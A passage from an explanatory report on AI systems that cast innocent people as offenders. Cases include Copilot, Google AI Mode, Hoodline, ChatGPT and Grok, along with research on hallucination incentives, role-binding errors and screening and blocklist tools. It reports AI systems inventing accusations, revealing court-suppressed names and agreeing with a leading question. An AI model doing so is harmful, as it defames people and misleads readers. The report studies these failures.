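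A lawyer warned him that a suit would be very expensive and that nobody could predict how long it would take or whether he would win. The latest account, Ibrahim's *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026), describes him as retired and says that when he sought legal action, "he initially failed". That might refer to the prosecutors' refusal or to a later civil claim. There is no report of a court ruling on what Copilot generated about him.

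The cause has only been inferred. Thorne attributed the error to the training data. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha, told the television programme that Microsoft combines Bing search results with ChatGPT, and that a narrative can arise when someone then writes about a person on Reddit, but he did not point to any such post. Jessica Heesen, an AI expert in the same programme, said only that Copilot is eager to answer and generates something. None of the three described seeing what happened inside Copilot.

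The home address and the defendants' ages suggest retrieval, since a model is much more likely to copy such details from a page than to reproduce them from a local newspaper story it processed once in training. But a model can also invent ages, and the association from training may have made it more likely to misread the pages. Microsoft could largely settle the question by publishing the passages Copilot retrieved, if it still has them.

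A milder version of the error occurs outside crime reporting. Jordan Baker reported in The Sydney Morning Herald in October 2025 that AI-generated answers had described two Australian reporters as the buyers of houses they had written about. A reader might suspect a conflict of interest. These two errors help explain the problem because the language of courts and crime cannot have caused them. Property stories often give the street, the price and the agent but not the buyer. If these stories also omitted the buyer, the reporter's byline was again a name with no obvious role in a story that left a role unfilled.

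### Asking who did it: the designer and the Grimmer case

Cheryl Grimmer was three when she vanished from Fairy Meadow Beach in Wollongong, south of Sydney, in January 1970. A man confessed to abducting and murdering her, according to Farid and Gramenz in *Cheryl Grimmer*. Australian media call him by the pseudonym Mercury. They may not publish his real name because he was a minor at the time of the alleged crime, according to Particle.news' *NSW Parliament Backs Grimmer Family, Removes Suspect’s Name and Flags May Inquiry*.

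In October 2025 Jeremy Buckingham, a member of the New South Wales parliament, named the suspect in the chamber, where parliamentary privilege protects members from legal action over what they say. The upper house then passed a motion supporting the family, with the name removed. News outlets could therefore report that a politician had named the suspect, but not who the suspect was, which gave readers a reason to search for the name.

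Google had made AI Mode available in Australia on 8 October, according to ADM+S's *Google's AI Mode* (2025). Baker reported in the Herald that, when asked who had killed Cheryl Grimmer, AI Mode named a designer at the newspaper as the confessed killer. The designer had illustrated a story about the case and received the usual credit on the page. None of the sources AI Mode cited supported its answer. Google quickly corrected the error, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

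This case is better evidence than Bernklau's that retrieval can lead an AI system to name someone who only worked on a story as the offender. Bernklau's name had been associated with crime for decades, and the model could have learned any of those associations in training. The designer's only known connection with the murder was a credit on one illustration, and the story it accompanied was apparently no more than a few weeks old. AI Mode therefore almost certainly found the connection on the web rather than learning it in training.

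UTS states as fact that Google's AI picked up the names of the illustrator and the victim and turned them into an accusation. That fits the facts of the case but doesn't identify which step failed. The software may have lost the word "illustration" when it extracted the text, or the word may have reached the model without affecting the answer. The credit's position may also have contributed, because a credit often sits directly under a picture, where a caption would normally name the person shown. If the picture represented the suspect, the plain text could have read as though the designer were the suspect.

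Readers had to open the links to discover the error. The same was true in the dispute that led a Munich court to rule against Google in 2026. The AI summary in that case cited a law firm's warning that, according to UTS, was about a different company.

### Why a missing name invites a guess

No lawful news report about Cheryl Grimmer names the man who confessed, because the law suppresses his name, and the correct answer was to say so. OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, offers an explanation of why a model would give a name anyway.

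The first part of the argument is about initial training. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as "Anna Keller's birthday is 4 May", and set a test that asks whether each one is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements and half are errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on the test must also generate errors:

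E ≥ 2M − V/W − δ

E is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and M is the share of test items it misjudges. V and W are the numbers of valid and wrong statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities for the accepted statements differ from their real frequency, and the paper argues that δ is small after initial training.

A model with no information about Keller's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the real date along with the 364 wrong ones. Since valid statements make up half the test, M is one half. No date passed the threshold, so δ is zero, and by the formula at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's answers, or 99.7%, will be wrong. This is consistent with a direct count, since 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

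A suppressed name is like that birthday, but it has far more possible wrong answers. Models also make mistakes about facts that rarely appear in their training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training.

Later training could still make all this harmless by teaching models to decline such questions. According to the paper, it often doesn't because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

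If a wrong answer instead lost the model c points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, guessing would raise the model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure of its answer. Ordinary grading sets no minimum confidence, and even 90% would be low for naming someone as a murderer.

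Training can also encourage models to guess, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn the model more reward than an admission of ignorance. Asking a model not to guess doesn't reliably prevent it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

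Their analysis also covers models that search. Retrieval helps when a page contains the answer, but when none does, guessing is rewarded as much as before. A model working from memory could pick any name, while a page about the Grimmer case supplies only a handful. Most of those names have an obvious role, such as Cheryl, the missing child, and Buckingham, the politician. A designer's name that had lost its label would be the one without a role. This might be why AI Mode picked the designer, but this is conjecture about a single answer, and nothing public shows how Google trained or graded the model.

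Before naming someone as a killer, software could check whether any retrieved passage says that person did it. In the Grimmer case, none of the cited sources said so. Some researchers consider errors of this sort unavoidable, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. But that proof doesn't show that a system has to make this particular error, and the paper also cites evidence that larger models can evaluate their own answers.

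### When the suppressed name is correct

In New Zealand, Google's AI correctly named people whose names the courts had suppressed. RNZ's *Google's AI has been breaching New Zealand court name suppressions* (2025) reports that the names appeared both in AI Overviews and in a feature that lists what other people have searched for. RNZ could not describe cases in which suppression was still in force. The one case it could describe was that of Tim Jago, a former president of the ACT Party who sexually abused two teenage boys in the 1990s. His suppression order had recently lapsed after two years. In 2024, a search for the name of the prominent political figure facing charges could return an answer that named him.

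RNZ asked Google how this had happened but had received no reply by publication. Steven Price, a media law expert at Victoria University, thought it was a new form of an old problem, in which somebody puts a name online and other people find it. He too was inferring the cause, but his inference is a good one because a blind guess would rarely have identified the right politician. A page linking Jago to the charges had probably reached the system.

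Google had done something similar before, and in that case it was clear how it happened. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, British outlets published the suppressed name of a man accused of killing a backpacker in New Zealand. Google then put the name in the subject line of an email to New Zealanders who subscribed to a trending-topics service. Google said that it "didn't receive an order to take action".

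The questions about Jago and Cheryl Grimmer's killer have the same form, and the different results probably reflect what was on the web. Better retrieval might have spared the Herald's designer, but only by finding the name Buckingham had spoken, which Australian law forbids anyone to publish. More accurate search therefore doesn't solve the problem. In both countries, the system needed to detect that the name was suppressed and report that instead of giving a name.

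Name suppression also makes a false answer harder to rebut. Normally a newspaper can clear someone by reporting who committed the crime. The Herald could say that its designer was not the killer, but it could not name the man who had confessed. And because Google's AI has sometimes revealed suppressed names correctly, a reader who knows about those cases has some reason to believe it when it gives a name that no newspaper has printed.

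## How prosecutors, whistleblowers and victims are given the offender's role

"Peter Lorenz robbed Marta Silva" and "Marta Silva was robbed by Peter Lorenz" describe the same crime. Linguists call Lorenz, who acts, the agent and Silva, who is acted on, the patient. English normally puts the agent first. In the second sentence, the words "was" and "by" show that the order is reversed, so a system that overlooks them will take the sentence to mean that Silva robbed Lorenz.

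The verb "charge" is particularly confusing in crime reporting. In "Prosecutor charged man with murder", the prosecutor brings the charge, but in "Prosecutor charged with murder", the prosecutor is the accused. The second headline would include "was" if it were a full sentence, but headlines usually leave it out.

Plausibility is usually enough to show who did what to whom. As Denning and colleagues point out, anyone can tell who kicked what in "the ball was kicked by the boy", and ordinary text probably contains few sentences in which such shortcuts fail. In crime stories, though, the shortcut protects some people better than others. A prosecutor is an unlikely murderer, but the finance chief of a company that paid bribes is a plausible briber, even if he reported the bribes, and a man shot by a masked gunman can easily look like a gangster.

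*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) removed that help by using an invented verb, "blorked", with nouns that gave little clue to its meaning. People were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones. Language models were reliably less accurate on passive sentences, and the paper concludes that they transferred what they had learned from one form to the other imperfectly at best. The people who settled on a meaning for "blorked" did no better than the rest, so they apparently relied on the grammar.

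### How a summary keeps the names and swaps the roles

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) distinguishes entity errors (a wrong name, number or subject) from relation errors (a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that distorts how the entities are connected). Software that only checks whether every name in a summary also appears in the article will miss relation errors.

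*LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether software can find mistakes in summaries of novels, includes planted errors of this sort. In one example, "A scolded B because B was late" becomes a sentence about the same two people in which A scolds B because A was late.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, studied errors that arose without anyone planting them. They had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 summarize conversations between a user and an AI assistant, and annotators marked the errors in 192 summaries. Three of their categories carry over to court reporting. Suppose the article contains the sentence "Prosecutor Jonas Brandt said that Peter Lorenz had emptied Marta Silva's account":

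| Error | Definition | What the summary might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | The wrong person speaks | Silva said that Lorenz had emptied her account. |
| Wrong linking | Items from the source are wrongly connected | Brandt said that Silva had emptied Lorenz's account. |
| Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said becomes a fact | Lorenz emptied Silva's account. |

Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of the summaries. In a trial report, this error can turn an allegation into a finding of guilt. About 24% of the summaries had at least one false statement about who spoke or in what order, so speaker misattribution affected at most that share. Speaker misattribution and wrong linking occurred mostly in the middle of the summary.

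These rates are a rough guide at most. The conversations had only two speakers, labeled "Human" and "Assistant", who should be much easier to tell apart than the dozen people in a long trial report. But newer models may well make fewer such errors.

### How a model connects a name to a role

Binding is the step in which a model connects the items that belong together, such as Lorenz and the fraud, so that it can retrieve one when asked about the other. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined it in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their sentences were of the type "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", but a list of convictions has the same form:

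> Lorenz committed the fraud, Weber committed the arson, Kraus committed the burglary. Who committed the arson?

A model can work out that the arson is in the second clause and take the name from there, which the researchers call the positional mechanism. It can also use one item to look up its partner directly (the lexical mechanism), or follow an internal pointer to the answer (the reflexive mechanism). To separate the three, the researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another, with the prompts designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer.

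In lists of twenty clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behavior of the model the researchers examined most closely. The positional signal was blurred there, and many of the remaining answers came from clauses near the one it indicated. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this. If a report names many defendants in a row, a model might therefore be more likely to assign a neighbor's offence to those in the middle. However, the experiment measured how a model answers after researchers tamper with it, not how often an untouched model gets such a list wrong.

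A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to link the items. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random pieces of text and a question about one noun. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct pairing from the model's internal activity. When the models answered incorrectly, the classifier still found the right pairing about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. In a similar test with six pairs, pushing the internal activity toward the classifier's reading raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also made some correct answers wrong, up to 36% of them in one model.

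So a model may have connected the fraud to Lorenz and still output "Brandt". But these were small models, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, already answered 97.9% of the questions correctly. A current chatbot that confuses two people in a short, clear article would be doing unusually badly.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 3,414 questions of Chinese law and included "party confusion", mixing up the roles of the parties, among 27 types of error. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one of these errors in 89% to 92% of attempts. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions, keeping multiple-choice and similar items only if six other models failed them every time. These rates also cover everything from wrong deadlines to invented statutes, so the rate of party confusion could be far lower.

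### A prosecutor: Hoodline and the San Mateo district attorney

Hoodline is a network of American local news sites that uses AI to write articles. In October 2024 its San Jose site published the headline "San Mateo County DA charged with murder amid ongoing search for victim's remains", as quoted in Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The headline falsely accused Stephen Wagstaffe, the county's district attorney (DA), or chief prosecutor. His office was prosecuting a local man for the murder.

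Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* credits a user of the social network Bluesky with working out what had happened. Hoodline's source was a post on X by the prosecutor's office. The name of the account was "San Mateo County District Attorney", and the post began with the name of the accused man. On X, the layout separates the account name from the post. Joined together as plain text, they read:

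> San Mateo County District Attorney [name of the accused man] …

English often puts a job title directly before a name, as in "District Attorney Stephen Wagstaffe". The merged text is therefore grammatical but false, and even a model with perfect binding would probably have read it the same way. The same fault occurred in the earlier hypothetical example, where Anna Keller's byline ran into a headline about a fraudster, but here it apparently happened in practice. Hoodline has not confirmed this, but the article's opening sentence contained exactly this sequence of title and name, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

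The article correctly named the man facing the charge and got only his job wrong. The headline left out his name but kept the wrong job. Since San Mateo County has one district attorney, the accusation fell on Wagstaffe, although the false sentence had not named him.

An editor could have caught this error without knowing anything about AI, because the article described the district attorney's own office helping to arrest him and didn't mention another office taking over the case. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who lives in the county, wondered about that omission as he read. He had found the story in Google News and overlooked the small "AI" mark beside the byline, which named Eileen Vargas, a reporter Hoodline had made up.

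After Techdirt's article, Hoodline added a note blaming a "typo" for making it unclear that the district attorney and the accused were different people. That describes the fault poorly, because a typo affects one article, while software that joins account names to posts could repeat the error for any police force or prosecutor whose posts begin with a suspect's name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* lists only this article, and nobody seems to have checked the rest of Hoodline's output for similar errors.

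### A whistleblower: Brian Hood

Brian Hood was the chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. A long criminal case followed, with guilty pleas and heavy financial penalties, but prosecutors never charged Hood. According to Wilding's *Test case tanks*, the Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage.

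Hood later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. In 2023 his constituents began telling him that ChatGPT gave a different account of events (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*). In that account, Hood had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and received a prison sentence (Sands, 2023, *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*). Hood told The Courier that ChatGPT gave the sentence as 30 months. The answers ran to five or six paragraphs, and some of them had all the names, dates and places right.

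This is a nearly pure case of role confusion, because the company, the bribes and the guilty pleas were real, but ChatGPT gave Hood the offender's role. Unlike Hoodline's software, ChatGPT was probably relying on its training data, as it generally did at the time, so the error can be explained without a badly formatted page. Nearly every article about Hood's part in the affair would also mention bribery, charges and courts, so co-occurrence could have linked his name to them. His job would have made the false version more plausible, because someone in charge of a company's money is well placed to pay a bribe.

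The order in which articles stated the fact may also have mattered. Models often show the "reversal curse", in which they learn a fact in one direction but can't retrieve it in the other. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that a model represents a person differently as the subject it reads about and as the answer it predicts, and fails to connect the two representations. A newspaper sentence such as "the man who exposed the bribes was Brian Hood" would then help a model answer "Who exposed the bribes?" more than "Who is Brian Hood?". This is a guess about ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it.

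In late March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a letter that gave it 28 days to correct the errors or face a defamation suit. Hood told The Courier that OpenAI first ignored the letter and then pointed to a small disclaimer about accuracy on its website. OpenAI later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past.

Hood told The Courier that he dropped the dispute mainly because a case in the Supreme Court would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the corrections had reduced the damages he could expect. But Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported that Hood's lawyer had confirmed that OpenAI settled and agreed to remove the false content. Both accounts may be true, since someone who can't afford a trial has good reason to accept a removal. Either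 way, the dispute ended without the court ruling that many people had hoped for.

Proving publication was another obstacle, according to Derek Wilding, a media law specialist in Sydney. Defamation requires publication to someone other than the person defamed, and each ChatGPT answer appears on one user's screen. Constituents had alerted Hood to the accusation, so it had reached other people, but showing that it had reached enough of them to justify large damages would have been much harder.

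### A victim: Milorad Trkulja

In June 2004 a man in a balaclava shot Milorad (Michael) Trkulja in the back at a restaurant in Melbourne. Trkulja was a music promoter who had hosted a television show for Yugoslav migrants. Nobody solved the crime, and the BBC's *Google loses Australia 'gangland' defamation lawsuit* cites a newspaper report saying police did not link it to the city's criminal underworld.

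A website called Melbourne Crime carried an article about the shooting with a large photograph of Michael Trkulja. Above it were nine pictures of people who had committed or been accused of serious crimes, according to Castelan (2012). Google's image search reproduced some of those nine pictures, so anyone who searched for Trkulja saw alleged murderers with captions that began "Michael Trkulja". Couples at a wedding refused to share a table with him.

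Trkulja's lawyers complained in 2009, and Google told them to contact the website's owner instead. In 2012 a jury decided that the image results implied he was so involved in crime that rivals had hired a hit man to kill him. It held Google liable only for the period after the complaint, from 11 October to the end of December 2009, and the judge awarded him A$200,000.

The jury found the same meaning in Google's text results, although it accepted Google's defence for them. The first of those results said that a "hitman" shot Trkulja in the back. That sentence correctly identifies the shooter and the victim, so a model that repeated it would not have assigned either of them the wrong role. But the word "hitman" implies that somebody paid for the shooting, which can lead readers to wonder what Trkulja had done.

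Trkulja sued again after Google removed some links but left his picture in the results for searches such as "Melbourne criminal underworld". Victoria's Court of Appeal threw the case out. *Case Law, Australia, Trkulja v Google LLC, The return of Trkulja* (Castelan, 2018) reports the court's reasoning that the results ran to 15 pages and also showed actors, politicians, lawyers and a tram, so no sensible user would conclude that everyone pictured was a criminal.

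In June 2018, five judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously disagreed. Someone who searches for underworld figures and sees a row of faces will naturally assume that at least some of them belong to the underworld. The court's summary, *Milorad Trkulja (aka Michael Trkulja) v Google LLC* (2018), explains that at least some of the results could convey that Trkulja was "somehow associated with the Melbourne criminal underworld". That possibility was enough for the case to continue, but the court did not decide whether Google had defamed him, and it left open the questions of publication and possible defences.

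Co-occurrence explains this case better than it explains any of the chatbot cases. The website had put a victim's photograph on the same page as pictures of criminals, and the search engine matched words to pages without representing who had done what. No sentence called Trkulja a criminal, but users drew that conclusion from where his photograph appeared. A chatbot that made the same connection would itself write that he was a criminal, and the Court of Appeal's argument about actors and trams would do little to help its developer.

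### A survivor: the Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer. According to 1News' *'Millimetres from death'* (2025), fragments were still in his head when he first saw fake images on social media that portrayed him as a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim.

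Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, supported the accusation. The Standard reports that users shared an answer in which Grok called a genuine photograph of the survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* (Wise, 2025) reports that a misinformation site then cited Grok as evidence.

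Hood and Trkulja were each connected with crimes that other people had committed, but nobody faked injuries at Bondi, so there was no real offender for Grok to confuse with Ostrovsky. Associations learned from older crime reporting are also an unlikely cause, because the attack was only days old and accurate reports linked his name to being wounded. The false posts are a more likely cause, because they made the accusation directly and in large numbers, and Grok draws heavily on posts from X.

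Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* offers some support for this. Users were also circulating an AI-generated picture of a make-up artist painting blood on a man who resembled Ostrovsky. When someone asked Grok about it, Grok wrongly called the picture real and added that "some online posts" disputed the attack itself. Grok had apparently drawn on posts of that kind, though this answer was about a different image.

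But ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot also judged the make-up picture to be real when Gizmodo tested them, and nothing suggests that they had been reading X. They simply failed to recognize an AI-generated image. Rumors about crisis actors can hardly explain two of Grok's other mistakes about the attack. It described a verified video of Ahmed al Ahmed, who took a gun from one of the attackers, as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and suggested that this too might be staged. It also identified another scene as a cyclone.

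The wording of the question may have mattered more than either co-occurrence or repeated false posts. The user had asked, "Does this image appear staged?" Like Bernklau's question to Copilot about whether he was really a convicted father, this question already contained the accusation, and Grok agreed. Repeated false posts explain the episode better than co-occurrence does, mainly because they explain why someone asked that question. It is uncertain whether they also shaped Grok's answer. xAI could test this by asking Grok the same question without access to X, and then a neutral question with access. A news agency that asked xAI for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

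### Judges, lawyers and other victims

There is little evidence beyond these people. Ostrovsky is a lawyer, but Grok's answer had nothing to do with his work. There seems to be no comparably documented case of an AI system naming a judge or a defence lawyer as the offender in a trial they took part in, although heise online predicted such errors in 2024. One possible reason for the lack of cases involving judges is that "sentenced" and "ruled" normally describe a judge's actions, and many judges also have an official biography online. Defence lawyers should be at greater risk, because news reports often put their names right next to their clients' and sometimes quote them giving the client's version of events.

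For victims, the lack of cases is even weaker evidence that the errors are rare. Many countries restrict naming victims of sexual offences, so their names may never enter the text that a model learns from or retrieves. Other victims may find a false accusation and keep quiet because correcting it in public would mean telling strangers about the crime.

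## How screening, threat-intelligence and moderation tools treat a mention as involvement

When Anna Keller applies for a bank account, the bank may search the news for her name and find 400 accurate crime stories under her byline. She can come under suspicion because much of the software that banks use for this looks for a name and a crime in the same article and leaves an employee to work out who did what. Security companies and social networks use tools with a similar weakness. These tools can harm people without stating anything false about them, by giving them a high score, putting them on a blocklist or deleting their posts.

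### Adverse media screening, step by step

Adverse media screening means checking a customer's name against news reports of crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) traces the practice in Europe to anti-money-laundering rules that first called for checks of reputable newspapers and later for automation.

A basic screening system first searches news articles for a bank customer's name, allowing for different spellings. It keeps the articles that also contain a listed word such as "fraud" or "arrested". Then it scores each match, for instance by how closely the name fits and how serious the crime is. An analyst at the bank reviews the matches that score high enough to trigger an alert.

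Suppose the bank screens both Keller and Peter Lorenz, the defendant. The name match is correct for Keller, because the byline is hers. The keyword filter then keeps far more articles for her than for him, so a score based on raw counts would rank her above him. Only the analyst can correct this, and would see within seconds of opening an article that Keller wrote it, but an analyst with a long queue of alerts may not open many.

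The screening company Castellum.AI describes this problem in *How to Optimize Adverse Media Screening for Key Compliance Use Cases*. It lists flagging a victim instead of the perpetrator, or an article's author instead of its subject, among the errors caused by common names. But mistaking a person's role in an article is a different error from confusing two people who share a name. A date of birth can clear a stranger who shares Peter Lorenz's name, but Keller's only confirms that she is the Keller in the byline. The company gives no real case of either error and advertises an 88% cut in false positives without explaining how it measured them, so its page is a reason to investigate the problem but not evidence of how large it is.

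Newer systems use language models to decide whether two records describe the same person. *How LLMs are changing screening* describes the method used by OpenSanctions, which compiles a database of sanctioned people and politicians. After conventional name matching proposes a pair, one model decides whether to merge the records and a second looks for reasons that decision might be wrong. If they disagree, a human decides. In one case, conventional matching gave a score of 0.97 to a pair of records for deputy members of the local councils in Schlins and Schruns, but the models kept the records apart because these are different Austrian villages.

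A check like that might have distinguished Ashley MacIsaac from the man whose convictions Google attributed to him. It wouldn't help Keller, because it establishes who a person is, not what the person did. OpenSanctions also expects its customers to use language models to sort their alerts, and points out that false positives become cheap "if a human never has to read them", though they are cheap only for the bank. In the basic system, only the analyst would notice that Keller was the author, so a model that replaces the analyst has to check for that too.

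### An AI agent that scores people

Chernakov and colleagues built a system that could do this. Their agent searches Google for a name, takes the first ten results, extracts the text and cuts it into overlapping pieces. For each document, a language model receives the most relevant pieces and answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 1:

- How confident is it that the document describes a person with this name?
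- How negative is the description of that person?
- How high-risk is the activity that the document attributes to that person?

The second and third questions include an instruction to consider only what the document explicitly states. The model then receives all the scores and their written justifications and produces a final score for how risky it would be to do business with the person.

The third question suits Keller's problem well. Her articles attribute only journalism to her, so a model that answers the question literally should give her a score near zero. But the score also depends partly on the text the model receives. The agent strips menus and other boilerplate from each page, and it could also remove the label on a byline, as AI search can.

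The researchers tested the agent with three models on four groups of people. The computer scientists, who publish often at major conferences, served as the group with presumably clean records. The mean scores were:

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politicians and other public officials | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
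| People on financial regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models clearly separate the sanctioned people from the scientists, but this is an easy comparison because prolific computer scientists seldom appear in crime stories in any role. A crude keyword counter would probably give most of them low scores too. The politicians are a more informative comparison because they do appear in crime stories for innocent reasons, such as commenting on a case. Their scores are low on average, but the paper describes individual scores as spread over the low to middle range and does not examine whether the politicians with higher scores had done something wrong or had only been mentioned. It also doesn't give the size of the groups.

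The paper does not test whether the agent can tell roles apart. Its example of understanding context is a language model distinguishing "arrested development of the project" from "arrested for fraud", which depends on the meaning of a word. A test for roles could take one set of trial reports and screen everyone they name, including the reporter, the prosecutor, the victim and the defendant. Since the documents would be the same for all four, the agent would have to understand who did what to score them differently.

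### Security reports and the lists inside them

Security researchers who uncover a hacking campaign usually publish a report with a list of "indicators of compromise". These are traces the attackers leave, such as web domains, file fingerprints and email addresses. Other companies copy the list into their own products, which block whatever is on it.

On 30 December 2025 Koi Security published such a report about a group it called DarkSpectre. According to The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025), the company judged the group to be Chinese and blamed it for malicious browser extensions that had affected more than 8.8 million users over seven years. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* counts 20 indicators in the report: 12 domains, three subdomains, four email addresses and one IP address. Analysts at another firm then started their own investigation from these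 indicators.

A report like this also contains domains and names that don't belong to the attackers. It links to the company's own blog, names the products that the attackers spied on and credits its authors. Software that extracts indicators can recognize a domain by its form, but the form doesn't show whether the domain belongs to an attacker or a victim. Names of people and hacking groups are harder to recognize, because an alias can be almost any word. The software has to label each name as an attacker, a victim or a researcher and then work out how they relate. A language model has to solve the same problem of connecting names to roles when it processes a trial report.

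Malpedia's *DarkSpectre*, an entry in a reference library about malicious software, shows how a tool could mistake a mention for involvement. The only people it names are the two Koi Security researchers who wrote a report exposing the DarkSpectre group. Their names appear between "Koi Security" and the report's title, which begins with "DarkSpectre". Malpedia has made no mistake, and a human reader will recognize a bibliography entry. But a program that searched the plain text for the people named closest to "DarkSpectre" would return the two researchers.

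### MeetingTV against Koi Security

MeetingTV, a startup that offers video meetings and webinars, says security products and network providers began blocking its services after the DarkSpectre report came out. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, learned of the report only because of the blocks. He asked several security companies why MeetingTV was blocked, and one told him it was relying on Koi. Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* reports that Koi had put MeetingTV's domain on its list of indicators.

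Koi removed one MeetingTV domain on 12 February 2026. In a correction quoted in Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, Koi acknowledged that the domain "appeared in code analyzed during our investigation" but added that there is no evidence connecting it to the group or its infrastructure. Malicious code may contain a domain because the program sends stolen data there, which would implicate the domain's owner, or because it watches for visits to the site, which would make the owner a target. The programmer may also have copied a few lines from somewhere else, in which case the domain's presence might mean nothing. Koi doesn't explain in the quoted correction which of these applied.

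MeetingTV sued Koi and its four founders in a federal court in Southern California on 18 March. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Koi in April and became a defendant in May. MeetingTV alleges that the connection is false, that Koi's AI-assisted analysis platform, Wings, produced it, and that Koi published it without enough human checking.

MeetingTV's main argument concerns a browser extension that Koi's report used to link one campaign to the wider DarkSpectre operation. TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'* names the extension as Twitter X Video Downloader and reports MeetingTV's claim that it never existed. Axios reports a narrower claim, that nobody can identify the extension among the ID numbers in the report, which could point to an AI error or some other basic flaw. This claim is easier to check but proves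 less, since a human analyst can also leave an ID out of a table. Axios adds that none of MeetingTV's filings contains direct evidence that AI produced the disputed findings. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) accordingly records AI's role as an allegation.

Koi replied that its report never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker and that cybersecurity research is protected speech. It also offered other explanations for the blocks, including past complaints about the platform and research in which another security company, Proofpoint, had labeled MeetingTV malicious. Robertson told Axios that the dispute with Proofpoint ended quickly. Palo Alto Networks has asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". No ruling on that request has been reported.

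Koi's first argument may well be right about the wording, since a list of indicators contains no statement about a domain's owner. But companies publish these lists so that others will block what is on them, and a firewall blocks an innocent entry just as it blocks an attacker's server.

The list also spreads more widely than the correction. The UAE Cyber Security Council sent out Koi's findings in an advisory with a file of indicators, and told recipients to block malicious domains and share the information with their subsidiaries. It is unclear whether the file included MeetingTV's domain, but copies distributed this way can stay in use after the original is corrected. Robertson told Axios that there are hundreds of such lists. Most of the security vendors he contacted did not answer or indicated that their customers would expect them to keep blocking the domains. By early June, some vendors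 had lowered the rating from malicious to medium risk. According to Techzine, Robertson also complained that Palo Alto Networks itself was still blocking his company.

ThreatCluster's *DarkSpectre*, a profile of the hacking group on a site that collects security news, lists an article about MeetingTV's lawsuit under "Recent Intelligence Reports". The article matches the topic because it mentions DarkSpectre, but it reports that MeetingTV denies any connection to the group. Software that counted how often the two names appear together would find a stronger link after the denial than before it.

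MeetingTV is a company whose domain Koi found in some code. It had not investigated the hackers, so its dispute shows how a mention can end up on a blocklist, but not whether extraction software also mistakes researchers for the attackers they write about.

### Using a word and mentioning it

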